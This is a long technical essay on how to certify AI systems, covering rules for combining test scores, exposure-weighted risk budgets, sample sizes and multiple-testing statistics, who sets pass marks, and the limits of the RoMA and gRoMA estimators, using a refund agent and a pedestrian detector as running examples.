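Suppose the refund agent has the results below, where each request falls under exactly one condition. In the last row, the payment goes through but the tool does not confirm it, and the agent fails if it pays again.

| Condition | Success rate | Pass mark | Share of requests | Failures as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.99 | 0.98 | 84% | 0.84% |
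| Unusual wording | 0.98 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.20% |
| New data format | 0.97 | 0.95 | 2% | 0.06% |
| Visible tool fault | 0.96 | 0.95 | 2% | 0.08% |
| Incomplete answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Lost confirmation | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.45% |

The four rules disagree about this agent:

| Rule | Result | Requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | At least 0.90 | Certify |
| Worst dimension | 0.55 | At least 0.90 | Reject |
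| All must pass | Five of six marks reached | All six | Reject |
| Exposure-weighted sum | 1.68% failures | At most 2% | Certify |

If the shop handles 500,000 refund requests a year, 5,000 of them lose their confirmation, and the agent pays twice in 2,250 of those cases. At €100 each, that costs €225,000. The average allows this because five good scores make up for the bad one. The exposure-weighted sum allows it because it gives a double payment the same weight as a needless handover to staff, and the failures together stay below 2%.

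### The average and the worst dimension

An average uses every result and is less affected by an unlucky score on one dimension than the worst-dimension rule is, so it is useful for tracking a product's progress during development. It is a poor basis for certification because high scores can offset low ones and because leaving out a score can raise the result. If the test of lost confirmations crashed and the assessor averaged the other five scores, the result would rise to 0.97. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release procedure for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, prevents this. Under its rules, missing evidence can lead to manual review or a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to release.

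The worst-dimension rule prevents a high score on one dimension from offsetting a low score on another, and it needs no weights. But it applies the same pass mark to every dimension. A mark of 0.90 is too low for ordinary requests, where it would allow 42,000 failures a year, and may be too high for a very rare fault.

The result also depends heavily on the hardest test. Dai and colleagues point out that if even the best model can only guess under one attack, the worst-case score mostly reflects that attack. They therefore divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a model trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. They applied this "competitiveness ratio" to 16 defended image classifiers and 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). With every attack weighted equally, the best average ratio was 67.76, while the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. The three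 leading models in the worst case ranked fourth to sixth on the average, so the choice between average and worst case changed which classifier came first.

The competitiveness ratio, like the ratio of changed to clean accuracy, can be high even when a classifier performs poorly. For example, if the specially trained model resists an attack on 20% of pictures, a classifier that resists it on 19% scores 95.

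*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) averages the worst one, three or five scores, as a compromise between the overall average and the single worst score. The refund agent's worst three scores average 0.82, which would fail a pass mark of 0.90. The benchmark combines scores only within a dimension. This is more suitable than combining them across dimensions, because several tests of the same weakness have more in common than a typing error and a double payment.

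### Separate marks

Under the all-must-pass rule, the assessor can base each mark on the harm a failure causes. Suppose the shop will accept at most 50 double payments a year. With 5,000 lost confirmations, the agent may mishandle at most 1% of them, which gives the mark of 0.99 in the table.

*ROBOGATE* (2026), a test procedure for robot arms that grasp objects, applies the rule to five measures. An arm must grasp successfully in at least 92% of attempts, drop at most 3% of objects and cause no collisions. It may take at most 1.1 times as long as a baseline and miss its grasp at most 1.2 times as often. *ROBOGATE* also reports a weighted score from 0 to 100, in which collisions count for a quarter. An arm with the worst possible result for collisions and full marks for everything else would score 75 but still fail, because the five limits decide whether it passes. The two limits set relative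 to the baseline are weaker safeguards because a slow, inaccurate baseline makes them easy to meet.

Separate marks can still be too strict if they ignore how often a condition occurs. Suppose the payment provider improves its service, so that only one request in 100,000 loses its confirmation. The shop would then see five such cases a year, and an agent with a score of 0.55 would pay twice in two or three of them, costing about €225. If staff cost €2 more per request than the agent, rejecting it would cost the shop €1 million a year. Yet the average, the worst-dimension rule and the old marks would all give the same decisions as before.

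The assessor can avoid this by basing the marks on frequency as well as harm. Five lost confirmations cannot produce more than 50 double payments, so they need no mark. The assessor has to do this before the tests, or a provider could call any failed dimension rare. Rarity alone does not justify dropping a mark. A fault that occurs five times a year would still need a strict mark if one mistake could empty the shop's bank account.

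### A risk budget

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification procedure modelled on aviation. In the first stage, an authority fixes the acceptable failure probability (δ) and the domain (ε), the range of changes the system must withstand. In the second, a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the authority certifies the system only if this bound does not exceed δ. Because δ is public before testing starts, nobody can adjust it to suit the result, and anyone can repeat the test against the same limit.

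When the domain contains several conditions, Levy and Perl treat δ as a budget:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here, εᵢ is one condition, such as glare, and ωᵢ is its exposure weight, the estimated frequency of that condition in use. Each condition can also have its own sub-budget δᵢ, as long as the sum of ωᵢδᵢ stays within δ.

They illustrate the idea with the camera of an emergency braking system, but give a number for only one of the three weights. Two details also need fixing before anyone could use the idea. The first is the unit. They take δ = 10⁻⁹ per operating hour from aerospace, but compare it with the probability that a change to a picture causes a misclassification. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every misread picture counted as a failure, the limit per picture would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

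The other problem is that their conditions (glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise) overlap. Noise has a weight of 1 because it is always present, so a test of noise in real driving would include pictures with glare, and failures on those pictures would count twice. Testing each condition alone avoids the double counting but misses failures that occur only when glare and scratches are both present.

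Dividing the domain into conditions that cannot overlap solves this. The budget below does so for the pedestrian detector, using illustrative figures. The authority allows the detector to miss up to 2.5% of pedestrians, counted per picture.

| Condition | Share of pictures with a pedestrian (ω) | Misses allowed (δᵢ) | Share of budget (ωδᵢ) | Misses measured | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
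| Neither glare nor scratches | 92% | 2% | 1.84% | 1.5% | 1.38% |
| Glare only | 5% | 6% | 0.30% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Scratches only | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | 8% | 0.16% |
| Glare and scratches | 1% | 16% | 0.16% | 40% | 0.40% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.50% | | 2.19% |

The total is within the budget, but when glare and scratches coincide, the detector misses 40% of pedestrians, more than the 16% allowed. The detector passes if the authority enforces only the inequality, which limits the total, but fails if the sub-budgets are binding. Enforcing the sub-budgets turns the procedure into an all-must-pass rule whose pass marks take exposure into account. An authority that adopts a risk budget has to state in advance whether the sub-budgets are binding.

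### Where exposure weights come from

Before deployment, there are no records of the system in use, so the weights have to come from other sources. The shop can count how often its staff lost a payment confirmation last year, and weather services know how often fog occurs. But deployment can change these frequencies. Customers may write more carelessly to a machine than to a person, and a fraudster who discovers that interrupting the connection produces a second payment will interrupt it on purpose. The past frequency of deliberate attacks is a poor guide to their future frequency, so attacks need their own pass mark, separate from the weighted sum.

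Test data can't replace such records. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues used an earlier version of the weighted sum. They divided a simple classification problem into 62,500 small cells and weighted the failure rate in each by the probability that the next input would fall there. They estimated these probabilities from the existing dataset, but warned that developers often balance their data across categories, so the data don't reflect real use. The detector's tests have this problem because half of their pictures contain a pedestrian, which would not be true of pictures taken on most streets.

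Zhao and colleagues also show how to account for uncertain weights. If w is the weight of a condition and f its failure rate, and the two estimates are independent, then the variance of their product is

f² · Var(w) + w² · Var(f) + Var(w) · Var(f)

Suppose the shop estimates that 1% of requests lose their confirmation, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and the agent fails 45% of such requests in testing, with a standard error of 3 points. These requests then contribute 0.45% to total failures, with a standard error of about 0.23 points, and nearly 98% of the variance comes from the weight, the 1% estimate. If we treat the other conditions as exact, the upper 95% bound on total failures is 1.68% + 1.645 × 0.23%, or about 2.05%, so the agent would miss the 2% limit that it met before. Better records of the payment tool might help, since more tests of the agent would hardly reduce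 the uncertainty.

The method assumes that the weights are independent, which cannot be strictly true because they add up to 100%. The effect is small here because any extra lost confirmations would mostly replace ordinary requests, which rarely fail.

An assessor without good estimates can calculate the weight at which the decision would change. The agent reaches the 2% limit when lost confirmations make up about 1.7% of all requests, assuming they replace ordinary requests. The shop may not know the exact frequency, but it may know whether 1.7% is plausible.

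### Harm that a total can hide

Exposure weights describe an average over all users, but most users differ from that average. In the detector's budget, scratches affect 3% of pictures. It is more likely that about 3% of cars have a scratched lens all the time than that every car has one for 3% of its journeys. People who live on the same street as one of those cars would then face the higher risk every day.

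The same can happen to a group of people. Suppose the detector misses every wheelchair user and 1.5% of other pedestrians, and wheelchair users make up 1% of all pedestrians. The overall miss rate is 0.99 × 1.5% + 1%, or 2.49%, which is within the limit of 2.5%. The smaller the group, the larger the share of it the detector can miss without exceeding the limit. Levy and Perl exclude fairness from their certificate, so a system that met their inequality in this way would still be certified.

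*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants, recommends reporting failures by type of case and operating situation because equal overall scores can hide where failures are concentrated. A certifier also needs to set separate pass marks for the groups it wants to protect. If these include wheelchair users, for example, the test must contain enough pictures of them to apply their pass mark. There are many possible groups, though, and each additional pass mark makes the test more expensive. The assessor can use the description of the system's intended use to choose among them, starting with groups that the system is likely to treat differently or that an error would harm most.

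### Safety as a separate constraint

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* averages consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score but treats safety separately, as a hard constraint. Rabanser and colleagues explain that safety violations are a "tail phenomenon", meaning that an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

A calculation supports their decision. They define safety as 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of a violation, where severity is 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for medium and 1 for serious ones. The agent in their example scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.80, including safety with equal weight would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, even though the agent causes catastrophes.

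But keeping the safety score separate does not solve the problem, because the score is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and never a serious one also scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), yet a shop would much prefer it to an agent that causes a catastrophe in every hundredth task. Rabanser and colleagues also do not say what score would satisfy their constraint. They plan to look for a principled way to include safety in the overall score, which would be worse for certification than keeping it separate.

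The argument also applies beyond the dimension they call safety, because a robustness test can reveal serious errors too, such as a double payment after a lost confirmation. Serious outcomes therefore need separate treatment wherever they occur. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends first setting hard caps on catastrophic events and violations of strict rules, along with minimum standards for the evidence that auditors need, and only then improving success rates, speed and cost. *AGO AI Quality Gate* has a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data, which block a release even if somebody has mistakenly configured the measure as information only.

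The assessor could therefore check the refund agent in three steps. First, wrongful refunds and double payments must each stay within a cap, regardless of the other results. Second, the agent must reach the minimum success rate for every dimension. Third, the exposure-weighted sum must stay within a limit, which restricts how much minor trouble the agent may cause overall.

### Who sets the limits

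Testing can show how often a detector misses pedestrians, but not how many misses are acceptable. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents a society tolerates in return for mobility. They insist that developers must not choose δ, but do not say how the authority should decide. Their own example is less strict, because the regulator and the developer define the limits of use together, and δ comes from aerospace without any public discussion of braking systems.

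Several other writers agree that the decision belongs to public bodies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns it to regulators acting through democratically legitimate processes, as in other high-risk industries. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how elected representatives, regulators and experts traditionally set such thresholds in the United States, and criticises AI developers for trying to set their own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risks. This shows expert support for independence from developers, but not what level of risk the public would accept.

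Developers know which pass marks are technically achievable, and no regulator could set one for every function of every product. But developers may treat what they have achieved as what is acceptable. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), the developers of a language model application derived their marks from pilot runs, to balance stability against the speed of deployment. They require the application to handle at least 95% of attacks and harmful requests safely, and call this "near-zero tolerance", although it allows up to one in 20 through.

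Some developers give no numbers at all, so there is no pass mark for a test result to miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for listing many factors it might consider when assessing its safeguards without giving thresholds.

Who sets each pass mark could reasonably depend on who bears the harm. The shop pays for double payments, so it can decide how many to accept. Customers lose money when the agent refuses a refund they are owed, and the shop gains from it, so a consumer authority or another body independent of the shop should set that mark. The case for a public decision is strongest for the detector, because pedestrians never agreed to it and cannot choose another one. Where no authority has acted, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to state and justify their limits openly and to consult the public, which at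 least lets outsiders dispute those limits.

### When no system passes

An all-must-pass rule can reject every system on the market. Developers may be able to reach each mark separately but not all of them together, because training a system to reach one may cause it to miss another. In *MultiRobustBench*, a rule that required only 4% of the attainable accuracy under each of the 180 attacks would have rejected all 16 classifiers. None had been trained against every type of attack, so the result doesn't prove that the rule is impossible to meet, but a regulator who needed a classifier at the time would have had none to approve.

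The regulator can then lower a mark, narrow the permitted use or accept that nobody deploys such a system for now. Lowering a mark is honest if the regulator states the additional harm. For example, lowering the mark for lost confirmations from 0.99 to 0.95 means that the shop must tolerate 250 double payments a year instead of 50. Lowering the mark until the best available system passes is less defensible, because the mark is then based on what the market offers rather than on how much harm is acceptable. Developers may also conclude that waiting for a lower mark is cheaper than improving their systems. An expiry date on the lower mark would reduce the incentive to wait.

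Narrowing the use often sacrifices less usefulness than it seems. The shop could program its payment software to block a second payment on the same order and send every unconfirmed payment to staff. Staff would then handle 5,000 cases a year, and the agent would keep 99% of its work. This would be a different system, so the assessor would have to test whether the block works and whether customers still get their money. For the detector, the equivalent might be a sensor that detects a scratched lens and switches off automatic braking until a garage replaces the lens, provided that the driver gets a clear warning.

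Refusing deployment is right if the remaining harm is unacceptable and no restriction reduces it enough. But the regulator should compare the rejected system with what people will use in its place. If a refund system is rejected because it sometimes pays twice, the shop staff who handle refunds instead will also pay some twice. A car without emergency braking does not brake for any pedestrian the driver overlooks, so rejecting a detector because it misses 6% of pedestrians when the pass mark allows 5% could lead to more deaths. The comparison also has to include harm the system introduces, such as braking for no reason on a fast road, and the possibility that drivers become less attentive once they rely on it.

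## How much testing a decision needs

A pass mark applies to the system's true failure rate, the share of all cases in its operating domain that it would get wrong. A test covers only some of those cases, so a bad system can pass by chance and a good one can fail. Before testing, the assessor has to decide what rate of each of these two errors is acceptable, which determines how many cases the test needs.

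### One dimension

Suppose the refund agent may mishandle at most 1% of requests whose payment confirmation gets lost. Call this limit δ. An agent that fails at exactly this rate handles one request correctly with probability 1 − δ, and n unrelated requests in a row with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. If the assessor certifies only after a test without failures, and wants such an agent to pass at most 5% of the time, the required number of requests is

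n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ)

For a limit of 1% this gives 298.1, so the assessor needs 299 requests. Agents with a higher failure rate pass even less often. If the assessor is willing to accept one failure, the test has to be longer:

| Limit on the failure rate | Tests if no failure is allowed | Tests if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
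| One in a billion | About 3.0 billion | About 4.7 billion |

The provisional specification for the refund agent included only 100 requests with lost confirmations. Even if the agent handled all of them correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, so the test could not show that the agent met a 1% limit.

The assessor has to set the number of allowed failures before the test. Suppose an agent fails once in 299 requests, and the assessor then extends the test to 473 requests and certifies the agent if it doesn't fail again. This gives an agent at the limit a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

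A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many good systems. An agent that fails on only 0.1% of requests, a tenth of the limit, passes the 299-request test 74% of the time. With 473 requests and one allowed failure, it passes 92% of the time.

Testing at 95% confidence means that a bad system has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a certified system has a 95% chance of being good, as people often assume, because that also depends on how many bad systems apply. Suppose 100 agents apply, of which 80 fail slightly more than 1% of requests and 20 fail 0.1%. If passing requires 299 requests without a failure, about four of the 80 and 15 of the 20 will pass, so roughly a fifth of the certificates will be false.

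### Several dimensions

If a system must pass every test to be certified, running more tests does not raise the risk of false certification. For example, an assessor might run six tests, each with a 5% chance of passing a system that is just too weak. A system that deserves rejection misses at least one pass mark, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test by luck. Because it must also pass the other five, its chance of being certified is no higher than 5%.

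Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, gave the proof for products that must meet several standards at once. His example is upholstery fabric, which has nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Some standards apply to averages and others to the share of samples that pass, and a realistic model of how all nine relate would be very hard to build. The proof doesn't require such a model because it holds whether or not the results are independent. This suits robustness testing, where failures on different dimensions overlap to an unknown extent. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, applied the same idea to the approval of generic medicines.

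The risk of wrongly certifying a system is greatest when it just misses one mark and is excellent on all the others, because then only one test has to go wrong. If it just misses two marks and the tests are independent, both have to go wrong, which happens 0.25% of the time. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a paper on planning experiments with several outcomes, gives the same calculation in general form and calls the method conservative for this reason.

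Requiring a system to pass several tests increases the chance of rejecting a good one. If each of six independent tests passes a good system 90% of the time, the system passes all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Raising this to 90% requires each test to pass a good system about 98.3% of the time. The figure will be higher than 53% if the assessor uses the same requests in all six tests and the failures coincide, but nobody can count on that in advance.

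The table shows how much testing a decision needs when the limit is a 1% failure rate and the agent fails on 0.1% of requests in every dimension. In every row, the risk of false certification is at most 5%.

| Failures allowed per dimension | Tests per dimension | Chance of passing one dimension | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 17% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 60% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 85% |
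| 3 | 773 | 99% | 95% |

With the shortest test, five out of six excellent agents would fail. The assessor needs about 4,600 runs instead of 1,800 to certify most of them.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions a remedy that needs less testing, which is to relax the level of each individual test. A certifier can't safely do this, because if each test ran at the 10% level, a system that just missed one mark and excelled on the rest would be certified almost 10% of the time. A different decision rule is also unlikely to help. Berger used an older result to show that, under somewhat stricter conditions, no other rule with the same risk certifies more good products, among rules where a better result never turns a pass into a fail.

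### Advertising whichever test passed

The calculation changes if a provider needs to pass only one test. Suppose an agent is just below the passing threshold on all six dimensions, and its provider runs all six tests and advertises any it passes. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%.

Medical regulators call this problem "multiple chances to win". *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) describes a heart failure drug that could succeed by reducing deaths or hospital stays, or by improving quality of life. With two independent measures, each tested at 2.5%, a useless drug has about a 5% chance of appearing to work on at least one. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger warns against confusing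 this "union-intersection" method with his own, because the union-intersection method requires each individual test to be stricter.

The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which concerns companies that compare two versions of a product on live users, requires this for the claim that at least one measure has improved, but not for the claim that none has become worse. For six dimensions, each test would use 0.83%, and a 1% limit on the failure rate would require 477 trials without a failure instead of 299. An assessor also needs this correction if an agent fails overall and its provider asks for a certificate that covers only the dimensions the agent passed.

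### Combinations of conditions

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Six dimensions with three levels each make 3⁶ = 729 settings, which require about 218,000 runs at 299 runs per setting. An excellent agent would also probably fail at least one of the 729 tests, because to pass them all 90% of the time, it would have to pass each one 99.986% of the time.

Software testers have long used smaller designs, called covering arrays, in which every pair of levels occurs together at least once. For three changes to the refund agent's conditions, with two levels each, four settings are enough instead of eight:

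| Setting | Date format | Customer's message | Payment confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual | Mentions the purchase date | Arrives |
| B | Usual | Order number only | Lost |
| C | New | Mentions the purchase date | Lost |
| D | New | Order number only | Arrives |

Setting D would reveal the agent that misreads a date when it has no other date to compare it with. But the design never combines the new format, an order number alone and a lost confirmation, so it cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

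One condition can also prevent another from taking effect. In setting C, an agent that notices the conflicting dates may hand the request to staff before it pays anything. No confirmation can then get lost, so the assessor has not tested the two pairs in this setting that include a lost confirmation. The assessor therefore has to check in the logs that each change reached the agent.

Six dimensions with three levels each give 135 pairs of levels, and 12 settings can cover them all. At 299 runs per setting, that is 3,588 runs. Covering every group of three levels takes about 33 settings, or 9,867 runs.

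Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions a typical failure requires. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared failure records from several kinds of conventional software in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). One or two conditions explained about 70% of failures in a web server and 97% in medical devices, and no failure they analysed required more than six. This supports starting with pairs, although about 30% of the web server's failures required three or more conditions.

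These figures may not apply to AI. In conventional software, a fault often lies in code that runs only when particular values occur together. A neural network's performance can instead decline gradually as several mild disturbances add up, with no single pair responsible. The experiments on simulated patients and robots described earlier confirm that combinations matter, but they cover too few combinations to show how many conditions must usually combine to make an AI system fail.

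The assessor can also draw settings at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use. After 299 such runs without a failure, the assessor can claim that the overall failure rate is at most 1%. This takes far fewer runs than testing each setting, but the claim is much weaker. If all 729 settings are equally common, one of them could fail every time and add only 0.14 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the 299 runs would have a 66% chance of missing that setting. The assessor therefore still has to test dangerous combinations deliberately.

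### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The formulas above assume that each run is an independent case. Running the same request five times does not produce five independent cases, because whatever makes the request difficult is present every time.

Khanal and colleagues cite GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. The model succeeded in 61% of single attempts, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have been expected to do that on only 1.9% of them (0.61⁸). The model evidently succeeded fairly reliably on some tasks and failed fairly reliably on others.

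A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information is lost. If each task is run m times and the results of two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then N runs are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate tasks for estimating the average success rate. A beta-binomial model that matches both GPT-4o figures has a correlation of about 0.42. If the refund agent behaved similarly, 200 requests with five runs each would be worth about 373 requests with one run each, rather than 1,000.

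Counting repeated runs as independent cases matters most when the limit is strict. Suppose the agent makes no mistake on 100 requests with lost confirmations, each run five times. An assessor who counts 500 independent cases would conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.6%. But if each request always produces the same result, there are only 100 cases and the rate could be as high as 3%. The limit of 1% lies between these two figures, so the test can't show whether the agent meets it. It would be better to run 299 different requests once each, and to repeat some of them to measure consistency. The requests also have to differ in substance, since 299 rewordings of the same complaint would share most of their difficulties.

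The pedestrian detector has the same problem even though it gives each picture the same label every time. In the fog test described at the beginning, it found 4,800 of 5,000 pedestrians, or 96%, against a pass mark of 95%. If the pictures are independent, the lower 95% confidence limit is about 95.5%, and the detector passes. Suppose instead that the engineers took 100 pictures on each of 50 drives, and results from the same drive have a correlation of 0.05 because they share the same fog, street and camera. The 5,000 pictures then provide only as much information as about 840 independent ones, the lower limit falls to 94.9%, and the detector fails. More pictures from the same drives would hardly help, so the engineers would have to drive on more foggy days.

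### Repeated attempts at certification

A provider whose system fails can submit it again without improving it. If the system is just below the mark and each attempt uses new test cases, it has a 5% chance of passing each time. Over five attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

Letting the provider retake only the failed dimensions makes this worse. Consider a system that is just below the mark on two dimensions, with independent tests. If it must repeat the whole assessment each time, its chance of passing within five attempts is about 1.2%. If it can keep earlier passes, its chance is 22.6% on each dimension and 5.1% on both. As explained earlier, old passes also stop counting as evidence once the developers repair the system.

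An assessor can divide the 5% allowance among the attempts. If the provider gets at most five attempts, each can use 1%, and a 1% limit on the failure rate then requires 459 tests without a failure. If the number of attempts is unknown, the assessor can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time, which keeps the total below 5% however many there are. The first attempt then requires 368 tests without a failure, and each later one requires about 69 more than the one before.

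It is safer to count every attempt at certification, even when the provider has repaired the system in between. Providers may object that a repaired system is a new product and deserves a new start. That is reasonable if the repair is real, but the assessor often can't tell beforehand, and a provider could use trivial changes to get one new start after another. A good repair should let the system pass the longer test anyway. The count has to include attempts with other assessors, or a provider could start again by changing firms.

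### Estimating very rare failures with RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Perl's certification procedure uses a failure rate taken from aviation, one in a billion. Verifying that rate directly would require three billion tests, which nobody can run on real traffic. They propose to verify it instead with two estimators, RoMA and gRoMA, which use a classifier's confidence scores to estimate the probability of failures that may never occur in the test.

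RoMA examines one picture at a time. As Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make random variants of the picture, typically 1,000, without changing any pixel by more than a set amount.
2. Run the classifier on each variant and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If not, apply a mathematical transformation (Box-Cox) that often makes them fit, and check again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
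4. Count how many standard deviations lie between the average score and a chosen threshold, and use the normal distribution to calculate how often a new variant would exceed that threshold.

In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 4% of variants should exceed it.

The confidence threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because RoMA counts a wrong label as a failure only if the classifier's confidence in it exceeds the threshold. Levy and Katz use this rule because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. If a car has no such warning, a detector that labels a pedestrian "empty street" with 55% confidence has still failed, but RoMA wouldn't count the failure if the threshold were 60%. RoMA also tests only random changes, so a good score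 isn't evidence that the classifier can resist an attack.

In tests on 10,000 small photographs, fewer than 13% had normally distributed scores before the transformation. The procedure produced a result for about 90% of the photographs in one experiment, and for 82% of cases in another that used changes of various sizes. If the classifier is weaker on the remaining cases, an average over the cases with a result could overstate its robustness.

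gRoMA extends the method from single pictures to a whole category, such as "pedestrian". Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, draw a sample of pictures from the category, discard those that the classifier gets wrong, run RoMA on the others and average the results. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of that average. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the inequality states that the chance of the average being too high by at least t is no more than e^(−2nt²).

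With 100 pictures per category, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane test was easier because all its pictures showed one type of Airbus that also appeared in the training data. The averages also leave out ordinary mistakes, because the method discards pictures the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7%, so it got about one in 16 unaltered pictures wrong.

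The error limit is weaker than it appears. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz chose a margin of five percentage points and calculated a chance of at most 0.16% that the error was larger. They assumed that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, but Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the scores cannot exceed, and a score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With those limits, testing 100 pictures shows only that the chance of a larger error is at most e^(−0.5), or 61%, which is almost no assurance. A 95% guarantee with the same margin would take 600 pictures, and the margin would still be ten times the estimated failure rate for cats.

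The main evidence that RoMA is accurate comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA's estimates with exact calculations on six small artificial networks. The estimates were off by at most one percentage point, but the true failure rates were high, ranging from 10.6% to 95.4%. At such rates, counting failures among 10,000 random inputs would be about as accurate, with a standard error of at most half a point, and would not require assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. RoMA estimated 9.6% for the network whose true failure rate was 10.6%. An error of one point is tolerable there, but it is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

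Levy and Perl suggest that the comparison also covered ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In the published results, the exact calculation timed out after 24 hours on all five networks, so there were no exact results to compare with RoMA's estimates. RoMA estimated failure rates of 0.8% to 2.8%, which are also far above one in a billion.

For very rare failures, the estimate depends on the extreme end of the bell curve. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to about six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 scores is usually little more than three above it. The test for normality therefore cannot confirm that the scores follow a normal distribution that far out. For example, the test would usually accept 1,000 scores from a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which exceeds six standard deviations about 400 times as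 often as a normal distribution does. Failing to detect a deviation from normality does not prove that there is none, so Levy and Katz's claim that the test guarantees sound results is too strong.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption of normality but needs impractically many samples. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size for one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. With a margin of one in a billion, the sample size is ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million samples a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly would need only 4.6 billion tests without a failure, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for far more variation than rare failures produce. A computer could generate that many test pictures by varying existing ones, but 46 million variants of each of 100 pictures would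 still cover only 100 scenes.

RoMA can help developers find which categories or pictures are least robust, and Levy and Katz found large differences between categories. RoMA can't support a certificate for a failure rate of one in a billion.

Engineers could instead try to reach such a figure with a backup. If two components each fail once in about 32,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in a billion cases. Each component would need roughly 95,000 tests without a failure, which is expensive but possible. Independence is harder to establish. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that agents built on the same model often fail together and warns against multiplying their reliabilities. A second copy of the refund agent that checks the first may misread the same date, but the payment software's block on second payments, described earlier, does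 not depend on the model.

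## Checking that the assessment measures what it claims

More testing reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot correct a mistake in the test. Suppose the refund agent has to handle 299 requests without a failure, and one in every hundred answer keys is wrong. An agent that never makes a mistake would then have only a 5% chance of passing, the same as an agent that truly fails on 1% of requests, and a longer test would lower that chance further.

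An assessment can go wrong in several places besides its answer key. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates three inferences that people draw from a score: that the system has the ability, that the ability carries over to real work, and that the system is safe to deploy. Each inference can be wrong on its own, and a pass or fail result doesn't show which one was. The paper recommends reading the logs, which record what the agent received, what it did and how the grader judged the result. Most of the checks that follow depend on those logs.

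### Faulty test items

An error in an answer key usually counts against the system. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore used only the other 26 tasks for its main results and compared those results with results on all 50.

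On the clean tasks, accuracy rose markedly for all agents, and scores for safety and predictability rose for almost all. The largest gain was in calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

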